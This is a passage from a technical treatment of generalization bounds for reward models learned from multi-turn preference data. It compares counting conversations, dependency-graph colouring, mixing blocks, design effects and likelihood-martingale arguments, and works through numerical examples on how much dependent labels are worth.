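The average of these $n$ losses is the same empirical loss as before, so training does not change. The target is now the expected loss on a new conversation between the same model and a new user, whereas the conditional risk concerns only the recorded conversations.

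In step 2 of the proof, one coin toss per conversation decides whether to exchange it with its twin. All ten turns move together, so a twin about tax law brings its own nine later turns with it. The complexity then has one random sign per conversation, and because the largest value of an average is at most the average of the largest values,

$$\mathbb E\sup_{r\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,\bar\ell_r(W_i)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\mathbb E\sup_{r\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,\ell_r(w_{i,t}).$$

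Each term on the right involves $n$ comparisons at turn $t$, each from a different conversation. These comparisons are independent, so the earlier calculation for linear rewards applies and gives $\sqrt{\rho d/n}$. McDiarmid's inequality applies because replacing a whole conversation changes the average loss by at most $M/n$. Localization also works, since the variance of a conversation's average is at most the average of the mean squares at its turns.

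Counting conversations weakens the guarantees because $n$ replaces $N$ everywhere. The margin for one fixed function rises from 0.027 to 0.086, and the global complexity from 0.07 to 0.22. The local rate becomes $50/1{,}000=0.05$ instead of 0.005. Leaving out the other constants, this increase in excess risk raises the limit on the typical error in a reward difference from about 0.3 to about 1. Reward differences in the running example never exceed 2, so the weaker guarantee is not very informative. To get back to 0.005, the developer would need 10,000 conversations.

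In return, the proof assumes nothing about what happens inside a conversation. Users may have different tastes, raters may tire, and some labels may repeat earlier ones. Training then approaches the reward function that predicts best on average, which may not be the true one. For linear rewards, the bound on the distance between the learned function and the best-predicting function still holds.

Real conversations vary in length. If the developer weights all comparisons equally in training, a conversation of 50 turns has five times the weight of one with 10, and the bound has to allow for the longest conversation. Giving every conversation the same total weight avoids this, but each label in a long conversation then counts for less.

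### Grouping by rater

The bound by Barreto and colleagues for a single fixed model rests on the same argument, with raters as the units. They also prove a version for logistic regression in which training chooses the model. If the weights have length at most $B$, the features have length at most 1 and there are $m$ raters, the excess risk is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{2B}{\sqrt m}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(6/\delta)}{2m}}$$

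plus a term like their bound for a single model. With $B=1$ and 1,000 raters, the two terms shown add up to 0.21 at 95% confidence, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. More labels per rater would not reduce them.

The proof of these two terms relies only on independence between raters, so both terms also hold for path-dependent conversations, with $m$ as the number of conversations. Only the remaining term requires each rater's comparisons to be independent, so that the variation within raters shrinks as each rater gives more labels.

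Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters to test how the number of raters affects a reward model that adapts to individuals. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs, and the raters labelled a training set of 60,829 comparisons. The model predicted the preferences of 500 new simulated users more accurately when more raters had labelled the training set. The raters never made mistakes or changed their minds, so the experiment isolates differences in taste from the other ways in which labels depend on one another.

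### Retrained models and returning users

If the developer retrains the model during collection, the proof holds only within each batch that a single model collects. Suppose five successive models each collect 200 conversations. The proof applies to each batch, but the developer fits one reward function to all five, and averaging the five bounds gives nothing better than the bound for one batch. The global complexity rises from 0.22 to $\sqrt{50/200}=0.5$. If the developer retrains after every conversation, each batch is a single conversation and the bound is useless. The sequential complexity of linear rewards, by contrast, stays at 0.07 however often the developer retrains.

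When users return for more conversations, the unit must be larger than a single conversation. If 200 users hold five conversations each, the unit is the user and the local rate is $50/200=0.25$. Choosing a unit is harder when the raters are separate people who each judge conversations by several users. One conversation shares its user with a second, which shares its rater with a third, and these links connect almost all 1,000 conversations into a single group. Counting groups would then leave one observation.

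Dependency graphs can handle conversations that share a person. The graph has a point for each conversation and a line between any two with a person in common. If we colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour, conversations of one colour are independent, and the usual inequalities apply within each colour. Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, traces this method to Janson (2004) and credits Usunier and colleagues (2006) and Ralaivola and Amini (2015) with using it for ranking problems, where training pairs overlap. If $\chi$ colours are enough, Hoeffding's inequality holds with $n/\chi$ in place of $n$.

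A fractional colouring can do slightly better, because it lets a conversation belong partly to several independent groups. If five conversations form a ring, each sharing a topic with the next, an ordinary colouring needs three colours. A fractional colouring can instead give weight one half to each of the five pairs of conversations that share no topic. Each conversation is in two of these pairs, so its total weight is 1. The weights of the five pairs add up to 2.5, which can replace $\chi$ in the bound.

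When users and raters are separate groups and nothing else links the conversations, the number of colours equals the largest number of conversations that any one person took part in, by a theorem of König. If that number is five, the 1,000 conversations count as 200 units. If 20 raters produced 80% of the conversations, at least one of them judged 40 or more, which leaves at most 25 units, fewer than the 50 weights that training has to estimate. Anthropic found a similar concentration among its crowdworkers.

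Colouring individual turns is no better than counting conversations. If all ten turns of a conversation depend on one another, they need ten different colours, so 10,000 comparisons again count as 1,000.

### Blocks for a sequence without breaks

Statisticians often have one long sequence with no natural breaks, such as a record of daily temperatures. They can still cut it into blocks if distant parts are nearly independent. *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (Yu, 1994) used this idea to extend classical empirical process theory to dependent data, by comparing the sequence with an imaginary one made of independent blocks.

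The method requires a stationary sequence, meaning that any stretch of it has the same distribution wherever it starts. It measures dependence by the β-mixing coefficient

$$\beta(k)=\sup_j\;\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{A}\big|\Pr(A\mid\text{everything up to time }j)-\Pr(A)\big|\Big],$$

where $A$ ranges over all events that concern only times $j+k$ and later. The coefficient is 0 if the past carries no information about anything $k$ steps ahead and close to 1 if it largely determines some feature of the future. A sequence is β-mixing if $\beta(k)$ goes to zero as $k$ grows.

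Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, combine blocks with Rademacher complexity. They cut $N=2a\mu$ observations into $2\mu$ blocks of length $a$ and consider every other block, which leaves a gap of length $a$ between neighbours. By a result of Yu's, replacing these $\mu$ blocks with independent ones changes the probability of any event by at most $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$. The standard proof then applies to the blocks. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $r$ in the class satisfies

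$$L(r)\le\hat L_N(r)+2\,\mathfrak R_\mu(\ell\circ\mathcal F)+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta')}{2\mu}},\qquad\delta'=\delta-2(\mu-1)\beta(a).$$

The sample size in the bound is the number of blocks, $\mu$. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) describes the technique as thinning the sample. Long blocks reduce $\mu$, but short ones may make $\delta'$ negative, and then the bound gives no guarantee.

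This can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when dependence fades quickly. Suppose the coefficient halves at every step, so that $\beta(k)=2^{-k}$. For 10,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, blocks of 15 keep the correction below half of the permitted failure probability but leave only 333 blocks, a third of the number of conversations in the running example. When dependence fades more slowly, the error can also shrink at a slower rate as $N$ grows. Yu proves that if the coefficients decay slightly faster than $k^{-s}$, the error for classes of finite VC dimension is of order $N^{-s/(1+s)}$. For $s=\tfrac12$ and $N=10{,}000$ this is 0.046, compared with 0.01 for $N^{-1/2}$.

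The mixing coefficients are also hard to check because, according to *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011), they cannot be calculated from data, although the blocked complexity can. PAC-Bayesian bounds such as those in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) use the same assumption.

Mixing is a poor assumption inside a conversation. As Schessl stresses, a language model conditions each response on everything said so far, and the rater also sees this text. The context at turn 10 therefore contains the opening prompt word for word. Let $A$ be the event that the context at turn 10 begins with a particular prompt. Once we have seen turn 1, we know whether $A$ will happen, but beforehand any particular prompt was very unlikely. So $\beta(9)$ is close to 1. A conversation isn't stationary either, since its context grows at every turn.

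A reward function might use only a few features of the context, and these could be nearly independent after several turns even though the text is not. Applying a mixing bound would then require evidence that both those features and the labels become nearly independent.

Joining the conversations end to end doesn't help. If the conversations are independent, dependence ends within ten steps, and blocks of ten leave 500 units. The method discards half of the conversations to create gaps that the breaks between conversations already make unnecessary.

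Dobrushin's condition is an alternative that does not require observations to be ordered in time. It measures how far changing one observation can shift the probabilities of another when all the rest stay fixed, and it requires the total influence on each observation to be less than 1. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* reports that, when the condition holds, learning needs far fewer samples than with thinning. In the earlier example with two kinds of user, one label can shift the probability of another by up to 0.36 in a ten-turn conversation. The total influence of the nine other labels is then 3.24, so the condition fails. In that example, it already fails at four turns.

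### How much ten turns are worth

If the ten labels in a conversation are copies of one another, counting conversations loses nothing. Otherwise, some of the factor of ten comes from the method of proof. The standard bounds cannot hold in exactly the same form for every dependent sequence, although Lauer argues that they do. In a dataset with 10,000 copies of one comparison, the average loss is the loss on that comparison, and adding more copies brings it no closer to its expected value. Lauer's proof pairs each observation with a second, independent draw and swaps the two, one pair at a time. This is the same step that failed for the two coins.

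For simple averages, survey statisticians have an exact answer. Suppose that every label has variance $V$ and that any two labels in the same conversation have correlation $\lambda$. The average of $T$ labels then has variance

$$\frac VT\big(1+(T-1)\lambda\big).$$

The design effect, the factor in brackets, is how much the shared conversation inflates the variance. It also follows from how Barreto and colleagues split the variance of a rater's average, where $\lambda$ is the share of the variance between raters.

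In the example with two kinds of user, $\lambda$ is 0.36, so ten turns give a design effect of $1+9\times0.36=4.24$. The 10,000 labels therefore give as much information about the average preference as about 2,360 independent labels ($10{,}000/4.24$). Making the conversations ten times as long would raise this figure only to about 2,730. Spreading the same 10,000 labels over 2,000 conversations of five turns would instead raise it to about 4,100. For the users who have no fixed taste but tend to repeat their last choice, the design effect is 1.95 and the effective sample size is about 5,130.

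Uneven conversation lengths reduce the effective sample size further. For a pooled average, $T$ in the formula becomes the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. If half of the 1,000 conversations have one turn and half have 19, the average length is still ten, but this ratio is 18.1. The design effect rises to 7.2, and the effective sample size falls to about 1,400.

The design effect is calculated for averages, so it is only a guide for a trained reward function. Putting the effective sample size of 2,360 into the local rate gives $50/2{,}360=0.021$, between the 0.005 for independent labels and the 0.05 for whole conversations, but no theorem above justifies this substitution. For maximum likelihood, the relevant correlation is between the error terms $\xi_{i,t}v_{i,t}$ (label noise times feature difference) at different turns.

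That correlation can differ greatly between features. If every turn offers a concise reply and a detailed one, a user with fixed tastes pushes the weight on length in the same direction at all ten turns, and its design effect is 4.24. If the differences between the two responses on the other 49 features are unrelated from turn to turn, the products for those features are uncorrelated, even though the noise may still be correlated. Their design effect is 1, and the average over all 50 features is only 1.06. A developer can estimate each feature's design effect by resampling whole conversations, as Schessl did for his text metrics, and comparing the spread of the fitted weights with the spread from resampling single turns.

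### When the label noise is a martingale difference

When path dependence is the only source of dependence, the label noise is a martingale difference. The feature difference is already fixed when the rater judges a turn, so the error terms $\xi_{i,t}v_{i,t}$ are also martingale differences and are therefore uncorrelated, even if all ten turns have nearly the same features. To leading order, the expected excess risk is still about $d/(2N)$, or 0.0025 in the running example, provided there are enough conversations.

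So the conversation-level proof doesn't have to lose the full factor of ten. The loss comes from the inequality that separates the turns, which allows for the turns being copies of each other. Keeping the ten error terms together under their shared random sign lets them partly cancel. Their average then has a mean squared length of order $d/T$ instead of $d$, and the complexity over $n$ conversations is of order $\sqrt{d/(nT)}$.

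The condition about the number of conversations matters because uncorrelated noise does not guarantee variety in the features. Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Learning from many trajectories*, work out how many independent sequences are enough. They study linear regression on $n$ sequences of length $T$, with $d$ input features and martingale-difference noise. Once $n$ exceeds a constant times $d$, the worst-case excess risk is of order

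$$\frac{d}{nT},$$

as it would be for $nT$ independent examples, and ordinary least squares achieves it. The sequences do not have to mix or settle down.

Their setup also allows a label to become the next input, as when the task is to predict the next state of a physical system. In dialogue, a chosen response similarly becomes part of the next context.

In place of mixing, Tu and colleagues require each sequence to contain enough variation. Writing $x_t$ for the inputs and $\Gamma$ for the matrix of their mean squares and products, averaged over the sequence, the condition for many sequences is

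$$\Pr\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(u^\top x_t)^2\le\varepsilon\,u^\top\Gamma u\Big)\le(c\,\varepsilon)^{\alpha}$$

for every direction $u\neq0$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. In words, a sequence must seldom have almost no variation in a direction where sequences usually vary.

One example in the paper draws the first input from a normal distribution and copies it for the rest of the sequence. With fewer sequences than features, some directions never appear, so nobody can learn all the weights, however long the sequences are. But the copied inputs meet the condition and each copy's label has fresh noise, so with enough sequences the rate is $d/(nT)$. In the corresponding preference dataset, ten raters would separately judge each pair of responses. There would be only 1,000 different pairs, but all 10,000 labels would reduce the error.

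In another of their examples, each sequence alternates between two halves of the feature space. The starting half determines which half the sequence is in at every later step, so the process never mixes, but any two consecutive steps cover both halves.

Dependence can increase the error when there are few sequences. For some linear systems whose past shocks never fade, Tu and colleagues prove that the error is at least of order $d^2/(n^2T)$ when $n$ is smaller than $d$. Ignoring constants, this gives 0.025 for ten conversations of 1,000 turns with 50 features, five times the 0.005 for 10,000 independent examples. Both cases have the same number of labels, so the number of conversations matters separately from the number of labels.

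The running example has 1,000 conversations and 50 features, or 20 conversations per feature. Whether this is enough depends on a constant that the theorem does not specify. For copied normal inputs with 50 features, the theorem requires the number of conversations to be about 170 times that constant, so 1,000 are enough only if the constant is below about 6.

Tu and colleagues assume that the linear model is correct and leave classification for future work. Their theorem doesn't cover users with different fixed tastes unless the model can tell them apart, because their label noise is not a martingale difference. It also doesn't cover retraining during data collection, because it requires independent sequences. Preference labels call for the logistic loss, whose curvature, unlike that of the squared loss, depends on the size of the reward difference.

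## What maximum likelihood still guarantees

Maximum likelihood has the same error bound for dependent comparisons as for independent ones if the class of models contains the true probability of every label given everything that came before it. The proof works with likelihoods, which suits the logistic loss. It also allows retraining during collection, because it follows each model from label to label and never swaps a comparison with a copy.

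### A product whose mean is always one

For comparison $j$, let $p_j(z)$ be the true probability of label $z$ given the whole history, including the context and the two candidates on the screen. Let $p^r_j(z)$ be the probability under reward function $r$. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

$$h_j^2(r)=1-A_j(r),\qquad A_j(r)=\sqrt{p^r_j(1)\,p_j(1)}+\sqrt{p^r_j(0)\,p_j(0)}.$$

The squared Hellinger distance between the true and predicted label distributions is 0 if they agree and 1 if they put all their probability on opposite labels. If the true probability of a label is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.7, the squared distance is 0.021.

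For a fixed function $r$, the square root of the likelihood ratio, $\sqrt{p^r_j(z_j)/p_j(z_j)}$, has expected value $A_j(r)$ given the history. In the example it is $\sqrt{1.4}=1.18$ for one label and $\sqrt{0.6}=0.77$ for the other, with equal probability, so its mean is 0.979. Each label therefore lowers the wrong model's square-root ratio by about 2% on average. Without the square root, the mean would be one for every model, right or wrong, and would not depend on the distance.

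Dividing each factor by $A_j(r)$ brings its mean back to one. When label $j$ arrives, all the earlier factors are known numbers, and multiplying them by something with mean one leaves the mean of the product unchanged. So

$$M_N(r)=\prod_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{A_j(r)}\sqrt{\frac{p^r_j(z_j)}{p_j(z_j)}}\qquad\text{satisfies}\qquad\mathbb E\,M_N(r)=1.$$

The users' messages and the candidate responses can follow any distribution, because their probabilities don't appear in the product. Their distribution may depend on earlier labels through the conversation or through retraining.

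By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean one reaches $K/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/K$. For a class of $K$ functions, a union bound and a logarithm give, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $r$ in the class,

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log A_j(r)\;\le\;\log\frac K\delta+\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_j(z_j)}{p^r_j(z_j)}.$$

The last sum is the log-likelihood of the truth minus that of $r$. For the maximum-likelihood choice $\hat r$ it is at most zero, because the class contains the truth and nothing in the class fits the labels better than $\hat r$. Since $-\log A$ is at least $1-A$,

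$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}h_j^2(\hat r)\le\log\frac K\delta.$$

With a million models and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 16.8, so the average squared Hellinger distance over the 10,000 comparisons of the running example is at most 0.0017. The squared error in a label's probability is at most twice the squared Hellinger distance, so the root-mean-square error in the predicted probabilities is at most 5.8 percentage points. This bound averages over all 10,000 labels, even though they come from only 1,000 conversations.

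*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives the corresponding bound for independent data, $2\log(K/\delta)/n$. It defines the squared distance without the factor of one half that is implicit here, so the two bounds are numerically identical. However, the bound for independent data averages over new contexts from the same distribution, whereas the one above averages over the contexts in the dataset.

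Both bounds shrink at rate $1/N$, faster than the $1/\sqrt N$ from Hoeffding's inequality. The standard proof needed localization to get the faster rate, but here the rate follows directly from the product, because the likelihood ratio of a nearly correct model hardly fluctuates.

The bound also holds if a developer checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. By Ville's inequality, the probability that $M_N(r)$ ever reaches $K/\delta$ is still at most $\delta/K$.

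### From label probabilities back to rewards

This bound limits error in probabilities, so large reward differences do not weaken it. The curvature $\kappa$ from the standard proof matters only when we convert the result to rewards. For the Bradley-Terry model, $-\log A_j(r)$ is at least $\kappa/8$ times the squared error in the reward difference. With a million models and reward differences between $-2$ and $2$, the root-mean-square error in the reward difference is therefore at most 0.36. If reward differences can range from $-10$ to $10$, the bound rises to 17, which gives almost no information because the error cannot exceed 20.

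Part of this loss is avoidable when the models have a wide range of rewards but the true rewards have a narrow one. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that the conversion factor grows exponentially only in the smaller of the two ranges. If true differences stay within 2 but the model class allows differences up to 10, the error in the reward difference is at most about 300 times the error in probability. The usual argument, which uses the smallest curvature over the whole range, gives a factor of 22,000.

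### Infinite classes need a cover that works everywhere

For an infinite class, we apply the bound to a finite cover and replace $\hat r$ with its nearest neighbour in the cover. If every reward moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the loss on each label changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. Half of this enters the bound, so the price of rounding is $\varepsilon N$ in total:

$$\text{average squared distance}\;\le\;\frac1N\log\frac{\mathcal N(\varepsilon)}{\delta}+\varepsilon,$$

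apart from a negligible error for the step back from the neighbour to $\hat r$. For linear rewards with 50 features, a radius of 0.005 is close to the best choice and gives 0.035. That is a weak guarantee. A function that scores all responses equally has a squared distance of only 0.029 when the true reward differences are 1. With 100,000 comparisons the limit falls to 0.0047. Large-sample theory suggests that the real distance at 10,000 is about 0.0006 when the noise is a martingale difference and the features vary enough.

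Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) use brackets instead in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The upper function in a bracket gives each observed label at least as high a probability as the model it replaces, so the replacement cannot reduce the likelihood. They require each bracket to hold for every pair of trajectories, and prove that for linear Bradley-Terry rewards the logarithm of the bracketing number is of order $d\log(BR/\varepsilon)$, where $B$ and $R$ bound the lengths of the weights and features. They assume independent data, but brackets that hold for every pair can also be used in the product above.

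Theory for independent data can use much smaller covers. *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy* (2021) defines brackets relative to a given distribution of contexts, so they may be inaccurate at contexts that seldom occur. In the models where users have an ideal length, suppose the lengths on offer are uniform between 0 and 1. For any threshold, a list of 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds then includes one that gives the same predictions at all but 0.1% of lengths. But a conversation that keeps halving the range can reach the gap between two neighbours on the list after about ten turns and stay there. Everywhere in that gap, one neighbour predicts 0.3 and the other 0.7. No finite list of thresholds is accurate at every length, which is how maximum likelihood could fail in the bisection example.

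The failure requires an infinite class. If the assistant can produce only a million different lengths, the class has about a million thresholds and the bound of 16.8 applies. Each threshold model is a distance of 0.021 from a fair coin on every label, so maximum likelihood has rejected all the thresholds after about 800 labels, with 95% confidence.

For smooth rewards, requiring the cover to be uniform has little effect on its size, but this simple use of the cover still loses accuracy. If entropy grows as $\varepsilon^{-p}$, the best radius gives an average squared distance of order $N^{-1/(1+p)}$. This is slower than the localized rate of $N^{-2/(2+p)}$, which *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy* also obtains, up to logarithmic factors, for maximum likelihood with independent data when $p$ is below 2.

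### When the class does not contain the true probabilities

The proof compares each model with the true probability of the label given the whole history. In the example of users who like either concise or detailed replies, that probability is 0.68 after the user has chosen one concise reply. A reward function that ignores the user and the earlier turns predicts 0.5. The squared distance between these probabilities is 0.017, ten times the limit of 0.0017. More data cannot reduce this distance, and it rises towards 0.051 as the user's taste becomes clear.

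The problem comes from the last term of the inequality for general $r$, which is half the amount by which the truth fits the labels better than $r$. If the class leaves out the truth, this term can be positive for $\hat r$, and in the example it grows with every conversation. Fatigue and anchoring have the same effect unless the model's inputs capture them.

Small departures from the model class do less harm. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, let each source's label probabilities deviate from the ideal ones in a way that depends on the history, as long as the deviations total at most $\omega$ over $K$ rounds. With $M$ sources, their algorithm earns a total reward within order $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$ of the best policy's, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Their algorithm gives less weight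 to comparisons where a deviation could do the most damage.

They also construct a case in which an algorithm that pools all labels as if they were unbiased has a loss of at least order $\min(\omega\sqrt K,K)$. For one source, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 50, the earlier expression is 150 and this one is 5,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The earlier result helps only if the deviations become rare. In the two-taste example, the average deviation is at least 0.18 at every turn after the first. The total exceeds 1,600 over the running example and grows with the number of conversations.

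DPO can violate the premise in another way when raters judge whole conversations. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) express the reward of a conversation in terms of the policy. Besides the log-ratios of the model's own responses, their formula has a term for how much better or worse the outside replies were than expected. In their application, the replies come from a Python interpreter, whose output is fixed once the model has written the code, so the term is zero. A human user's reply is not fixed by what the model wrote, and Xiong and colleagues warn that their loss is then biased. Labels for single turns avoid this problem because the rater judges the candidate responses before the user replies.

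### What the bound leaves open about other contexts

A total of 16.8 limits the average error but allows large errors on a few comparisons. In the running example, the fitted reward could be as wrong as its range permits on 38 comparisons and exactly right on the other 9,962. If tax law came up in only three conversations, the fitted reward could rank all answers about tax law in reverse order and still satisfy the guarantee.

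The bound extends a little beyond the recorded text. If we divide each factor by its average over the next user message, the two candidates and the label, the product still has mean one. The limit of $\log(K/\delta)$ then applies to the expected squared distance at each turn given the history before that turn. *FLAMBE* (2020), a paper on reinforcement learning, proves a guarantee of this kind for contexts whose distribution depends on earlier examples. Its proof uses a tangent sequence of history-dependent twins, like those in the sequential version of step 2. The twins are independent given the original data, and this independence is enough because the proof compares averages of exponentials without exchanging anything.

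We can also start with the recorded contexts and convert to conditional averages afterwards. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) includes an inequality for non-negative terms of size at most $R$: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sum of their conditional expectations is at most twice their actual sum plus $4R\log(1/\delta)$. Applying it to a million models requires another union bound and raises 0.0017 to about 0.01, so dividing by the full average is better. Either way, the expectation is over the next turn of a conversation that has already reached a certain point, so it doesn't cover the conversations that a different policy would have produced.

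### How preference learning uses these arguments

The theory in Xiong and colleagues' work comes closest to a likelihood argument over a whole adaptive dataset. In each round, the algorithm uses all earlier data to choose two policies, each policy produces a trajectory, and the rater gives one verdict on the pair. The algorithm then refits the reward to all the verdicts so far and keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a constant times $\log(KT/\delta)$ of the best, where $T$ is here the number of rounds. One policy follows the best-fitting reward, while the other explores where the remaining functions disagree.

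Assuming that the class contains the true reward, they bound the total shortfall of the first policy. The part that comes from learning the reward is of order

$$\frac B\kappa\sqrt{d_{\mathcal U}\,T\log(KT/\delta)},$$

where $B$ is the largest reward and $d_{\mathcal U}$ measures how often a new comparison can surprise a model that fits the earlier ones. With $B=1$, $d_{\mathcal U}=50$, a million models and 10,000 rounds, this comes to 1.8 per round before constants, although the whole reward range is 1. It falls to about 0.2 at a million rounds.

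Xiong and colleagues' experiments do not test this theorem directly. They trained several open models to solve mathematics problems in up to six rounds with the interpreter. One of them, Gemma-1.1-it-7B, improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on a set of school problems over three rounds of training. The labels came from checking final answers rather than from noisy Bradley-Terry choices. For exploration, they mixed samples from the current and previous models instead of searching for disagreement.

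Kim and colleagues analyse on-policy DPO, in which each round collects a new batch from the latest policy and trains on that batch alone. Given the latest policy, the prompts, responses and labels in the batch are independent. Their proof therefore applies the square-root argument separately to each batch, with a cover that holds for all contexts, and takes a union bound over rounds. Writing $n_k$ for the batch size and $\gamma r_k$ for the radius of the reward class, they limit the mean squared error in the label probabilities to

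$$\frac4{n_k}\Big(d\log(3\gamma r_kn_k)+\log\frac3\delta\Big).$$

For 50 features and a radius of 1, this is 0.21 for a single batch of 10,000. For five batches of 2,000 it is 0.88, which exceeds the largest possible error in the running example (0.58). The likelihood martingale can pool all five batches, which gives 0.07. But 0.07 is an average over old and new policies. Kim and colleagues need accuracy on the newest policy's responses, and its data become more informative as the policy improves. They also study single-turn prompts drawn from a fixed distribution.

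In *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (2025), Lu, Lee and colleagues also assume that each new prompt is independent of the history, which rules out path dependence. They want to learn which of several language models is best for each prompt. Their algorithm uses all earlier results to decide which two models to compare next, so the comparisons depend on one another. To handle this dependence, they use concentration inequalities for matrix martingales. They obtain an average shortfall of order $T^{-1/2}$ over $T$ rounds and show that the estimates are approximately normal, so a developer can calculate confidence intervals.

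*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) covers the case where a developer wants predictions during collection and the model can change after every label. A forecaster that averages $K$ models, weighting each by its likelihood so far, has a total logarithmic loss at most $\log K$ above that of the best model, so the summed squared distance of its forecasts is at most of order $\log K+2\log(1/\delta)$. But an average of several Bradley-Terry models usually isn't a Bradley-Terry model, so the forecaster doesn't provide a single reward function for training a policy.

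The martingale argument also holds when the learner requests fewer labels, if it decides whether to request each one before the judgement is made. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, draw two reward functions from a distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate and request a label only if such draws are expected to disagree enough about the pair. Unlike Anthropic's rule of dropping weak preferences, this changes which comparisons enter the dataset but not the probability of the label.

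### The cost of adaptive collection in a linear model

Adaptive collection can make the estimate of a single weight much less accurate, even when the label noise is a martingale difference and the model class contains the true model. Suppose raters like one feature of a response, with a true weight of 1, and are indifferent to 49 others. For each of the 49, the developer first collects 100 comparisons between responses that differ only in that feature. The 49 estimated weights are then close to zero, each with a standard error of 0.2.

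Next, the developer retrains the model to follow these estimates. In the remaining 5,100 comparisons, one response has the feature that raters like and also differs from the other in all 49 features, each by one seventh of a unit in whichever direction the estimates favour. Raters respond only to the feature they like, so the true reward difference is 1. But the fitted model attributes part of it to the other features. Their estimated contribution is

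$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{49}|\hat\eta_i|\approx\frac{49\times0.16}{7}\approx1.1,$$

because the average absolute value of a normal error with standard deviation 0.2 is 0.16. The fit therefore gives the popular feature a weight of about −0.1 instead of 1. Had the developer chosen the 49 directions in advance, the errors would mostly have cancelled, and the weight would have had a standard error of about 0.2.

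This is consistent with the likelihood bound, since the fitted model predicts the recorded comparisons well and is wrong about one that never occurred, in which the responses differ only in the popular feature. For linear rewards, the bound limits $(\hat\eta-\eta^*)^\top V(\hat\eta-\eta^*)$, where $V=\sum_jv_jv_j^\top$, to a constant times $d\log N$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in any one direction is then at most of order $\sqrt{d\log N}$ standard errors. For comparisons fixed in advance, the error is usually within two standard errors, however many features there are. The error of 1.1 is more than five standard errors, so the factor of $\sqrt d$ is not just a weakness of the proof.

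Choosing some comparisons without using the current estimates reduces the problem. If 1,000 of the 5,100 later comparisons had varied only the popular feature, the error in its weight would have fallen from 1.1 to about 0.13. Lu and colleagues' algorithm includes such comparisons by choosing some pairs at random during its first stage. Kim and colleagues propose a version of DPO that draws half of each batch from a distribution fixed before training and chosen to keep the largest prediction error small.

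## Local complexity for martingales

When the entropy of a class of reward functions grows as $\varepsilon^{-p}$, the likelihood argument with a single cover bounds the average squared distance at order $N^{-1/(1+p)}$. For independent comparisons, localization improves this to $N^{-2/(2+p)}$. A proof of the faster rate for conversations needs substitutes for three tools that assume independence: symmetrization near the best model, Talagrand's inequality, and the comparison between a function's size on the sample and its size in the population.

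A local Rademacher complexity includes only functions within a small population distance of the best one. This makes symmetrization a problem, because the sequential version replaces the recorded contexts with worst-case ones, on which two reward functions that nearly agree in ordinary conversations may disagree strongly. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Online Nonparametric Regression*, instead measure the distance along the path that the signs select and subtract a multiple of it from the signed sum, which gives an offset complexity.

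Talagrand's inequality has a partial substitute, which David Freedman published in 1975. Let $D_1,\dots,D_N$ be martingale differences that never exceed $a$, and let $V$ be the sum of their variances given the history. For all positive $u$ and $v$,

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}D_j\ge u\ \text{ and }\ V\le v\Big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{u^2}{2v+2au/3}\Big).$$

Like Talagrand's inequality, Freedman's gives a smaller margin when the variance is small, as it is for functions close to the best one. But Talagrand's inequality bounds the largest deviation over a whole class, whereas Freedman's applies to one function at a time, so a proof for martingales has to combine it with a cover of the class.

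The population can mean either the next turn given the history or a new conversation. The next turn is easier. Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026), in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, prove that if a function $g$ is fixed in advance and $g^2$ is at most $a$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[g(w_j)^2\mid H_j\big]\le\frac32\cdot\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}g(w_j)^2+\frac{3a\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

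The proof follows Freedman's method. It works because the conditional variance of $g^2$ is at most $a$ times its conditional mean, so a function that is small on average also fluctuates little. The turns do not have to mix, and the developer may retrain the model during collection. A guarantee for new conversations needs further conditions.

### Subtracting a multiple of the squared function

Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, study the offset Rademacher complexity for independent data. For a constant $c>0$ it is

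$$\mathfrak R^{\text{off}}_N(\mathcal G,c)=\mathbb E\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(s_j\,g(w_j)-c\,g(w_j)^2\Big),$$

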